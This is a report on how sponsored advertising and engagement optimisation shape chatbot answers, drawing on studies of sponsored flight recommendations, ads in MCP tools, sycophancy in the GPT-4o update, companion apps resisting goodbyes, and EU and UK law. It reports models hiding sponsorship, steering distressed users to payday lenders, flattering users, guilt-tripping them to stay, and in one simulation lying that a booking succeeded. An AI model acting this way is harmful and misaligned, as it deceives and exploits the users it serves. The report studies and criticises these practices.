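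Whether the buyers lost out is less clear. When offered a dollar in place of their book, similar shares of all five groups kept the book, between 30% and 39%. When they learned which books had been sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that faced persuasion and by about 1 point in the search group. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cautions that which product gets selected does not measure how much the buyer benefits. The sponsors were also chosen at random, which made the test milder than a real market, where the most eager sponsor may be one whose product would not be recommended on merit.

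### Whose side the models took

Salvi and his co-authors instructed their chatbots to persuade, whereas Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, studied what models do when a company only suggests favouring a sponsor. They tested 23 models from seven families, mostly as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything, encouraged the model to prioritise certain airlines but did not require it to.

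The researchers devised seven conflicts between the interests of the user and the sponsor. A model could recommend a more expensive product, interrupt a purchase to offer an alternative, describe the sponsor in flattering terms, hide the sponsorship, hide a drawback such as the price, push a service the user didn't need, or push one likely to do harm. In the simplest test, the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other flight, and 18 of the 23 models recommended it more than half the time.

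| Behaviour | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | 83% | 50% | 37% | 28% |
| Described an unrequested sponsored flight more favourably | 96% | 36% | 19% | 2% |
| Left out that this flight was sponsored | 37% | 89% | 70% | 98% |
| Suggested a payday lender to someone in financial trouble | Over 60% | 71% | Over 60% | 0–1% |

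The second and third rows cover cases where a user asked to book a particular airline and the model brought up a sponsored rival. Claude 4.5 Opus did best on three of the four measures and worst on disclosure, so a good result on one measure is weak evidence of good results on the others. The researchers found no false statements about either flight in these replies, so a regulator who checked only factual accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

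Models also treated richer and poorer users differently. On average they recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who didn't. To separate the possible reasons, Wu and colleagues fitted a formula to the models' choices:

Log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = baseline − β × (extra cost ÷ user's wealth) + γ × commission

Log-odds express a probability in a form that lets separate influences be added together. Here β is the weight a model gives to the user's loss, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's gain. An extra $700 is 70% of the wealth of someone with $1,000, but only 0.35% for someone with $200,000. Most models responded to the user's loss, and fewer responded consistently to the commission. This is better than considering only the company's gain, but a rich customer still paid more and got nothing extra for it.

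Most models recommended the sponsor less when the system prompt said to serve only the customer, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more, often recommending it over 90% of the time. A company that relies on such an instruction would have to test it on the model it uses.

### Prompts that users can add

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The main result held up, with the models recommending sponsored flights about half the time. On GPT-3.5, increasing the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 raised the rate by about 80 percentage points, while increasing the commission from 1% to 20% changed it by at most 7 points.

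They then added a short request to the user's message, to see whether a customer could escape the effect.

| Request added by the user | Sponsored choice, ten open models | Sponsored choice, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
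| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The table request was the most effective, and anyone can use it. But it also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which rules out the sponsored flight when it is more expensive. The study didn't test a table without this price rule, and someone buying running shoes for sore knees doesn't necessarily want the cheapest pair. The model was also given every flight. A neutral table would look just as reassuring if a company had already removed the best alternatives from the list.

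Maier and colleagues did not test these requests in the payday-loan case, and they argue that someone in financial distress is in no position to shop around. In that case, the two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts may be too high because the researchers searched replies for lenders' names and phrases like "payday loan", so a reply that warned against such loans would also have counted. They read 30 random replies and estimated this error at below 2%, but that sample is too small to establish such a low rate.

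The figures on hidden sponsorship need similar care, because both teams used another AI model to judge the replies. When Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three judges, one flagged hidden sponsorship in 5% of them and the other two in about a third. The judges agreed much more closely on whether a model had mentioned the sponsored flight at all.

### How a paid mention could enter an answer

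All of these experiments put the sponsor into the model's instructions. This method takes the least work, since a company can change sponsors by editing a few lines. It also makes the promotion easiest to label, because the company knows which product it is promoting and its software can search the reply for the product's name.

Outsiders can test for such an instruction by asking the same question many times. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as how much the paid intervention changes the likelihood that a model recommends a product. Suppose a chatbot recommends a shoe in 30% of relevant conversations without payment and in 40% with it. A tester would need about 350 conversations of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If payment raised the rate only to 32%, the tester would need about 8,400 of each. Outsiders rarely have access to the unpaid version. The company,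 or a regulator with access to the system, could delete the instruction and repeat the test.

Sponsors can also influence an answer through the text a chatbot retrieves. Many chatbots search for documents before answering and base the reply on what they find. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) proposes fetching sponsors' material alongside ordinary results and letting the model combine them. Paid material can still be labelled if the software keeps track of it. Labelling is harder if a sponsor pays to move a favourable review up the search ranking, because the payment then affects which evidence the answer uses without adding an ad to it. Qiu and Mei point out that detecting this would require access to the ranking scores, which outside auditors seldom have.

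Sellers can also influence retrieval without paying the chatbot company, which can't label promotions it doesn't know about. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment in which altered web pages made Bing's chatbot 2.5 times as likely to recommend a product.

The third way, described in *Advertising in AI systems*, is to train a model on examples of well-placed ads so that it gets better at blending them into its answers. A company could go further and train a model to favour one brand. This would leave no instruction to delete and no retrieved document to trace. A tester might find that the model recommends the brand unusually often, but couldn't tell from the answers whether someone had paid for this or the brand was popular in the text the model learned from. Proof would have to come from training records, contracts or staff.

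Some influence would put no brand name in the chatbot's answer to label, regardless of how it was introduced. In Qiu and Mei's example, a leading treadmill manufacturer pays for a chatbot to advise people to buy a good treadmill. The advice may be sound, but it leaves out the option of running outside.

A company can avoid most of these problems by having the model write the answer before any ads are added. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which the model produces an ordinary reply and separate software inserts finished ads between its paragraphs. Advertisers bid on broad categories such as hotels, so they never see the conversation, and the company can screen and label each ad in advance. Sponsors can't change the answer's description of their rivals, provided the company keeps the two systems apart.

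The company would still have to decide where to put the ad. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 18,576 human judgements of replies that differed only in the position of the ad. People tended to prefer positions where the ad was less visible, and labelling it shifted their preference towards the end of the reply. Users' preferences are therefore a poor guide to good disclosure, because people may overlook the ad in the position they like best.

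### Ads that only software sees

An AI agent that shops for someone may read ads that the person never sees. Agents often connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to tools. If a user asks an agent for running shoes, it might call a shop-search tool, receive a list of products and summarise it. The user sees a paid product on that list, or any label marking it as paid, only if the model includes it in the summary.

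Sponsored recommendations already appear in chatbots' answers, though rarely. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 publicly accessible MCP services in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on 579, or 0.57%. Test queries returned ads from 226 services. The true number is probably higher, because the study couldn't examine services that require a login.

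Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads the researchers collected had an explicit "sponsored" label, and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure they looked for, such as the advertiser's name or the reason for showing the ad. About 65% of the links hid their destination. Many of the ads were affiliate links, which pay the tool's operator a commission if someone buys. The commission gives the operator a reason to change its recommendations, though an affiliate link doesn't prove that it did.

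Some tools adapted their ads closely to the request. The researchers scored the overlap between two sets of ads from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Repeating a query gave an average overlap of 0.94. Changing the topic reduced it by 0.42, and changing only the purpose, for instance from a general question to an intention to buy, reduced it by 0.40. The disclosure did not change with the purpose.

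Even when an ad is labelled, an agent may leave out the label when it answers the user. Pouryousef and colleagues did not test what agents pass on, but the models in Wu and colleagues' flight test left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. If agents left out the labels in search results at the same rate, only about 3% of the ads would reach the user with a label. This is a rough illustration, since a model may treat a label in a search result differently from a sponsor named in its instructions.

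Labels can also affect the agent. Qiu and Mei cite experiments in which shopping agents penalised products labelled "Sponsored" and favoured those with the platform's endorsement. This could protect users from paid rankings, but it also gives sellers a reason to omit the label or present an ad as an endorsement. The agent's choice of tool matters even more. If it searches Expedia and never opens Booking.com, it won't consider anything sold only on Booking.com, and users couldn't learn this from product labels.

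Ad blockers offer little help, because the standard list of advertising addresses matched only 4.5% of the ad links. Regulating advertising networks would not be enough either, since the tools' operators inserted at least 54% of the ads themselves. Pouryousef and colleagues propose adding a standard field to MCP results that marks each paid item and gives its advertiser, the reason for showing it and the link's real destination. The user's app could then display the label regardless of what the model wrote. Operators would have to fill in the field honestly, but apps could catch some who didn't by checking links for affiliate codes.

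## Chatbots trained or designed to hold attention

A chatbot can serve its maker's interests over the user's even when nobody has paid for an ad. Social networks rank posts by how likely people are to click or keep watching. A chatbot company can similarly record which replies earn a thumbs-up, keep people talking or bring them back the next day, and train the model to write more like them. Companies have published tests of chatbots optimised for user approval or conversation length, but it is much less clear how much of the flattery and clinginess in chatbots comes from such optimisation.

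### Turning attention into a reward

In 2023, the companion app Chai, whose chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters, tried to make its chatbots better at holding users' attention. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. In the simplest version, the researchers labelled each chatbot reply in past conversations as engaging if the user answered it, so the last reply in a conversation counted as a failure. A reward model trained on these labels then picked, from several drafts, the reply that the user was most likely to answer. Hackenburg and colleagues later used the same method for persuasion.

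Suppose an app sends whichever draft the user is most likely to answer. If a user writes that it is getting late, "Sleep well" might have a 30% chance of getting a reply and "Wait, I had a dream about you" an 80% chance. The app would send the second, which could keep the user awake even if nobody designed it to do that.

In randomised tests, this kind of selection made conversations up to 70% longer and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%. The team did not retrain the chatbot itself, although it planned to.

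Meta optimised for approval instead. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions people can leave on Meta AI's replies. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI in their second week. They trained a model to predict hearts, added its predictions to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on real users.

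| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The gain in hearts was small in absolute terms, from about 1 per 1,000 messages to 1.28. The model became more cheerful, but it also exploited people's tendency to leave a heart when a conversation ends. Both optimised versions asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the third version sometimes said goodbye for no reason. Training for approval can therefore shorten conversations, so a company could train its model to please and still truthfully say that it doesn't maximise time spent.

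### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is an unusually well-documented case of optimising for approval and getting bad results. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores a model's replies on several reward signals during post-training, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users, and makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

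To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 10% of the total score, the honest reply wins 0.77 to 0.63. At 40%, the flattering reply wins 0.72 to 0.68, even though the main signal still scores it lower.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. ChatGPT began to flatter people, and OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

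The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them regardless of the facts. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test had liked it.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), cites four employees as saying that people who tried this version were also more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that the version was too eager to keep conversations going. Neither account shows that OpenAI trained the model on return visits. But choosing between finished versions by how many people return is also a form of optimisation, much like the selection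 between finished replies in Chai's app.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The company later said it would test for sycophancy before releases and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version was also too flattering, and it remained the default until the less validating GPT-5 replaced it in August. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, although these cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

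OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It introduced reminders to take breaks, but said it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October the head of ChatGPT sent staff a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but they are a poor measure of usefulness by themselves because they also count people who come back for flattery.

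### Apps that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps try to stop people from leaving. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged a few messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They ran 200 of these conversations on each of six apps and classified the replies.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Carried ads |
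|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average was 37.4% across the first five apps, or about 31% including Flourish, a wellness app. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, followed by implying that the chatbot would suffer if they left.

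To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot named Jessie for 15 minutes and say goodbye. They then randomly varied Jessie's reply.

| Jessie's reply | Average time stayed | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wished the person a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Wanted to say one more thing | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabbed the person's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
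| Complained of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Asked if they were leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Begged them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Curiosity kept people in the conversation after the "one more thing" reply, while anger at the other replies led to short bursts of messages. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. Many also answered out of politeness. In a sample of 250 people who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

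The curiosity hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. In another experiment, people who read the begging or arm-grabbing messages said they would be more inclined to stop using the app, but the curiosity hook had no such effect. A company that removed only the tactics that annoyed its customers would therefore keep the most effective one.

The effects were small in absolute terms. The most effective hook added less than a minute and a half, in a paid study whose instructions told people to wait for Jessie's reply. The researchers did not test whether it brought anyone back the next day. Begging someone to stay is too open to count as manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition, which requires the influence to be hidden. The curiosity hook fits that definition better because the user can't tell whether the chatbot has anything more to say.

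De Freitas and colleagues left open whether these replies came from training, developers' instructions or something else. Comparing the apps doesn't settle the question. Chai carried ads and had published its method for making conversations longer, yet it had the lowest rate of such replies among the five apps that used them. Some of the behaviour may be role-play, because language models learn from fiction, where characters often beg each other not to leave. Chai's team had trained its 2023 chatbot on novels.

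### Training that singles out vulnerable users

The year before the GPT-4o update, a simulation showed that training a chatbot on user ratings could lead it to encourage harmful behavior, a much worse result than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used AI models to play the users and rate a chatbot's replies, and repeatedly retrained the chatbot on the ratings. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs. Some users gave good ratings when it encouraged them to give in, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and to treat everyone else appropriately.

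In a simplified example with 1,000 users, a model that always gives sound advice pleases 980, and one that always encourages people pleases the other 20. A model that can tell the two groups apart pleases all 1,000, so training rewards it for identifying the 20 people whom encouragement can harm.

Safeguards sometimes made the problem harder to see. One booking assistant learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about the booking but began steering people away from making one. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the models' scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harm. The therapist trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

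Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what this training can produce but provides little evidence of how common the result is in real products. It is still the closest parallel to behavioural advertising in this area, because the model inferred a user's weakness from what they had said and used it, although nobody had chosen to target it.

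### Flattery with and without a profile

Ordinary flattery is a looser parallel, because a model can flatter someone it knows nothing about. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Meta researchers Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much a user profile adds to flattery. They gave 14 models some statements that called for agreement and others that called for correction or qualification, then counted how often the models agreed when they shouldn't have. Putting a matching user profile directly before the statement raised this rate by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation with a different persona also raised it, so some of the increase came from having any personal context at all.

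The same researchers tested the common explanation that human raters teach models to flatter. In three large collections of ratings, people chose the more agreeable reply only slightly more often, by 1.5 to 10.6 points, and often because the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they prefer. In Community Alignment, a collection designed to capture diverse values, raters favored the less agreeable reply to such claims by 2.3 points. Of the three collections, Chatbot Arena's votes are probably the most like the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI used, which makes its larger gap relevant to products like ChatGPT.

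A company can also make its model flatter users by trying to make it kind. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge that graded replies for values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than models whose judges played down these values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly selected values sometimes increased and sometimes reduced inappropriate agreement.

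Even measuring flattery is difficult. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) found that replies that scored as more socially sycophantic were also more receptive, a quality that helps people talk across disagreements. A company that trained its model to do well on such a test might make it colder without making it more honest.

### Evidence about a deployed product

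Many ChatGPT users believe that its flattery is a deliberate business decision to keep them engaged, according to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026). Their suspicion is reasonable but doesn't show what the company did. Chat logs alone can't settle the question either. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience predicted conversations at least 50% longer. But people already absorbed in a chatbot may be more likely both to prompt such messages and to keep talking.

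A company's business model is also weak evidence. Every reply costs money to generate, so a subscriber who chats for hours may be less profitable than one who asks two questions and keeps paying. Advertising changes this because a longer conversation has room for more ads. OpenAI therefore has a reason to want long conversations, one it didn't have when it made its August 2025 statement.

The most direct evidence of whether a chatbot was trained to hold attention would be the company's list of reward signals and their weights, and the measurements it used to choose between versions. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI disclosed that the new signal was based on user ratings but gave no weights. OpenAI could also run a long experiment in which a randomly chosen group used a model trained without those ratings. If the other users spent more time on ChatGPT but were no more likely to say a month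 later that it had helped them, the ratings would be increasing attention without much benefit.

Outsiders could repeat the farewell test on every new version of an app. This would reveal a change in behaviour but not its cause, and it could easily miss manipulation aimed at a few people. If a chatbot manipulated only the most vulnerable 2% of users, and did so in half of their goodbyes, 200 tests with typical users would find about two cases. Auditors would be much more likely to find the manipulation if they ran 200 tests with accounts that resembled the vulnerable users.

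## European and British rules on targeted advertising and on manipulation by AI

Two European Union laws could apply when a chatbot uses what people tell it to sell them things. The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, limits the data that online platforms may use to target ads. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm. But the DSA's strictest advertising rules are written for social networks and similar platforms, and the EU regulates ChatGPT as a search engine. The AI Act does cover chatbots, but ordinary shopping will rarely involve enough harm for the ban to apply.

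### The advertising rules in the Digital Services Act

Article 26 of the DSA bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling with special category data. It uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their health or interests. The ban applies even if the person has consented. In 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by the LinkedIn groups they had joined, after campaigners complained that membership could reveal sensitive data such as political opinions.

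Article 28 goes further for children by banning ads based on any profiling of a user whom the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. The platform does not have to collect more data to determine whether a user is a minor, so this protection depends on what it already knows.

Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise make it hard for them to choose freely. It makes a large exception for practices that EU consumer law or the GDPR already covers, which excludes some of the best-known cases of deceptive design. A cookie banner with no "reject" button, for example, is mainly a GDPR matter.

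These three articles apply to online platforms, which the act defines as services that store information for users and spread it to the public at their request. Small companies are exempt. Other duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| DSA rule | Who must follow it | Does it bind ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
| No ads based on profiling with special category data | Online platforms | Probably not |
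| No ads based on profiling of known minors | Online platforms | Probably not |
| No deceptive or manipulative interfaces | Online platforms | Probably not |
| Public archive of ads | Very large platforms and search engines | From January 2027 |
| Assessment and reduction of risks, including from ads | Very large platforms and search engines | From January 2027 |

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. According to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has four months to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing the service's risks to minors, fundamental rights and users' mental well-being.

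ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA) rests on its web search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that most people use ChatGPT differently, because it often answers without searching. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". It is unsettled whether the chat function will ever be designated separately, but OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as one.

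The act's two bans on profiling for advertising apply only to online platforms. Under the act's wording, it is hard to call ChatGPT's chat function an online platform, because a private chat isn't spread to the public. Instagram and Snapchat are platforms. If Meta used a European's chat about an illness to pick an ad on Instagram, it would break Article 26. OpenAI could probably show the same ad under the chat itself without breaking that article, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR. This is odd, since the person has confided the same thing in both cases.

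The public archive requirement will apply to ChatGPT's ads. For each ad, OpenAI must publish the content, the advertiser, who paid, when it ran, how many people it reached, and the main criteria used to include or exclude particular groups. The entry must stay up for a year after the ad last appears. The Commission has already enforced this duty against X, which it fined €120 million in December 2025, partly because of defects in its ad archive.

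An archive would make some outside audits much easier. For the study of neighbourhood income and ChatGPT ads, researchers had to collect the ads through simulated accounts. With an archive, they could start from every ad shown in the EU. The gym chain that aimed an ad at people who want to cancel their membership would probably have to disclose that hint, because it was a main criterion for choosing the audience.

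But the archive is not allowed to contain personal data about the people who saw an ad, so it can't show the conversation that came before it. This omission matters more for a chatbot than for a social network. If a business's AI agent talks someone into buying a treadmill over twenty messages, the archive might hold only the first line, which the person clicked. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, vetted researchers can request non-public data if they are studying the service's wider risks. That may be the only way to learn, for instance, how often ads follow conversations about loneliness.

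### Privacy law in Germany and Britain

Data protection law fills part of the gap, because it binds any company that uses personal data, whether or not it runs a platform. In late August 2026 OpenAI added advertising to its European privacy policy. Cornelißen (2026) found in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that the policy describes three options for people on the free and Go plans. The first is personalised ads, which draw on earlier chats, account data and device data, and require consent. The second is generic ads, which use the current chat, location, time of day and type of device, and which OpenAI justifies by its "legitimate interests". The third is a free version without ads but with further restrictions.

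German authorities responded before personalised ads had arrived. On 1 October, Lower Saxony's data protection authority, LfD Niedersachsen (2026), publicly warned about the privacy risks of personalised advertising in AI chatbots. Stiftung Datenschutz's *DatenschutzWoche vom 05. Oktober 2026* (2026) reported that Hamburg's authority published its own advice at about the same time. According to the foundation, OpenAI plans to build personality profiles from past and current chats.

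A German ruling against Snap suggests that OpenAI's generic ads could also face legal problems. Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued Snap over My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat. In *33 O 120/24* (2026), the Landgericht Köln, a regional court, barred Snap from using personal data gathered through My AI for advertising in the way a pop-up had described to users, unless it has a legal basis. The court also barred Snap from pre-ticking consent boxes and from preselecting alcohol and gambling as ad topics in minors' accounts. Each violation can cost Snap up to €250,000.

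The part of the ruling that matters most for other chatbots concerns sensitive data. Föhlisch explains in *LG Köln* that the court required explicit consent for processing such data even when users volunteer it. People constantly volunteer such data to chatbots, for example by writing, "My eczema is bad again, which washing powder should I buy?" An ad for washing powder would be contextual, but the context includes a health condition, and under the GDPR a company can't use health data on the basis of legitimate interests alone. OpenAI's rule against ads near personal health topics would avoid the problem only if its software caught every such message. The ruling comes from a court of first instance and concerns Snap's pop-up, so other courts may not follow it.

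Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, reached a similar view in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November. The title refers to a rough history in which websites first sold ads directly, then through automated auctions, and now increasingly with language models and AI agents. The paper's central finding is that these tools create no new data protection requirements for online advertising, although they can change how companies need to apply the existing ones.

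The ICO concludes that a company that hands a campaign to an AI agent remains responsible for what the agent does with personal data. The company has to understand which inferences influence the choice of ad, including any that amount to special category data, and it can't rely only on a supplier's contractual assurances. The ICO also says people should be able to recognise an ad and understand how their prompts affected it. It warns that systems may infer things a person never said and would not reasonably expect them to infer, as Target did with its pregnancy score.

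The ICO also sees possible benefits, such as fewer companies handling each person's data, as is already the case with ChatGPT's ads. In May it had advised the British government to relax a different rule. Its *Report for DSIT on changes to regulation 6 PECR for online advertising* (2026) proposed letting publishers show some ads without asking permission to store or read information on a person's device, subject to safeguards. If Parliament agrees, Britain will require fewer consent banners for ads but keep its other privacy rules for chatbots.

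Data protection law is less useful once a company has valid consent. A person who agrees to personalised ads has agreed to a use of their data, but may not know how persuasive the resulting conversation will be. The AI Act addresses that problem more directly.

### What the AI Act bans

Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. Breaking it can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI system only if all of the following are true:

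1. **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously perceive, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. **Distortion.** The aim or the effect is to change someone's behaviour materially.
3. **Impaired decision.** The technique appreciably reduces the person's ability to make an informed decision, and they decide something they otherwise would not have.
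4. **Harm.** The result causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The system must again materially distort behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. But the provision does not require proof of a hidden or deceptive technique, so it can cover pressure that the target is fully aware of.

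The Commission's guidelines on the bans, published in February 2025, interpret "purposefully" more broadly than the word seems to suggest. The term can cover a system that learns to manipulate from its training data or from human feedback without anyone intending it to. This fits the experiment in which a chatbot learned to encourage drug use among the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it. A company that had taken proper steps to prevent such behaviour would be in a better position than one that never checked for it. On this point the guidelines are closer to Zardiashvili's definition of manipulation, which includes carelessness, than to Susser and colleagues', which requires an intention to hide.

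Under the guidelines, personalised advertising is lawful in principle. An ad that AI has tailored to someone's preferences isn't inherently manipulative if it uses none of the banned techniques and doesn't exploit vulnerabilities in ways the act prohibits. The act's preamble similarly protects "common and legitimate commercial practices" that comply with other laws. But the guidelines' examples of manipulative techniques include highly persuasive messages that are tailored to a person's data or weaknesses and lead to significant harm. Whether personalisation is allowed therefore depends largely on the harm it causes.

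The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means.

### Telling people that they are talking to AI

A separate duty, in Article 50 of the AI Act, has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The duty matters less for ChatGPT, whose users generally know it is AI, than for a shop's customer-service chat, where "Emma" might be a person or a model.

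It does little against commercial persuasion, because the user still doesn't learn that a shoe company is paying for the advice. Rules about hidden sponsors come from older laws. The EU's E-Commerce Directive, adopted in 2000, requires online services to make ads recognisable and to identify who is behind them, and consumer law also bans hiding a seller's commercial intent. A recommendation with a hidden sponsor would probably break both.

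### A separation and a shopping spree

*From Large Language Models to Long Lasting Manipulations* (Mooij and Puri, 2025) describes someone distressed about a relationship who asks a chatbot for advice. The chatbot recommends self-care through shopping and provides links to clothes and shoes. Suppose further that the user is a man whose partner has just moved out, and that the chatbot remembers this for six weeks and keeps steering him towards things it says will make him feel like himself again. He spends €6,000 on a watch, a new wardrobe and a retreat in Portugal, without being told that sponsors paid for the suggestions.

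| Provision | What must be proved | Where the case may fail |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 26 | A platform targeted him by profiling with special category data | ChatGPT is probably not a platform, and a separation is not special category data |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A manipulative or deceptive technique changed his decisions and caused significant harm | He might have bought the things anyway, or could afford them |
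| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | The system exploited his age, disability, or social or economic situation | Heartbreak is none of these |
| Consumer law on undue influence | The company knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair his judgement | The company may say that only its software knew |

The DSA could apply if the chatbot were part of a platform and the man had also revealed special category data. Mentioning sleeping pills would point to his health. Naming a former husband would disclose such data too, because the Court of Justice has held that a partner's name can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation. The fact that he is newly single is not special category data, although it may be more useful to an advertiser than his religion, which is covered.

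Article 5(1)(b) probably does not help him, although its wording seems to fit his case. Under the Commission's guidelines, loneliness and similar troubles are not a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can have them. Temporary hardship such as unemployment or heavy debt may count, so he might qualify if he had lost his home in the separation. This repeats an old pattern in consumer protection. Zardiashvili recounts that policymakers long treated people as vulnerable only if they belonged to a labelled group, such as minors or people with mental disabilities, until research on cognitive biases showed that everyone else could be exploited too.

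Article 5(1)(a) remains, and the guidelines refer cases of exploited loneliness to it. The secret payments make the technique much easier to prove. They are deceptive, and because they break consumer law, the company can't claim the protection for legitimate commercial practices. If the chatbot had labelled every sponsor, a regulator would have to show that the timing and the emotional appeals were manipulative by themselves, which is harder.

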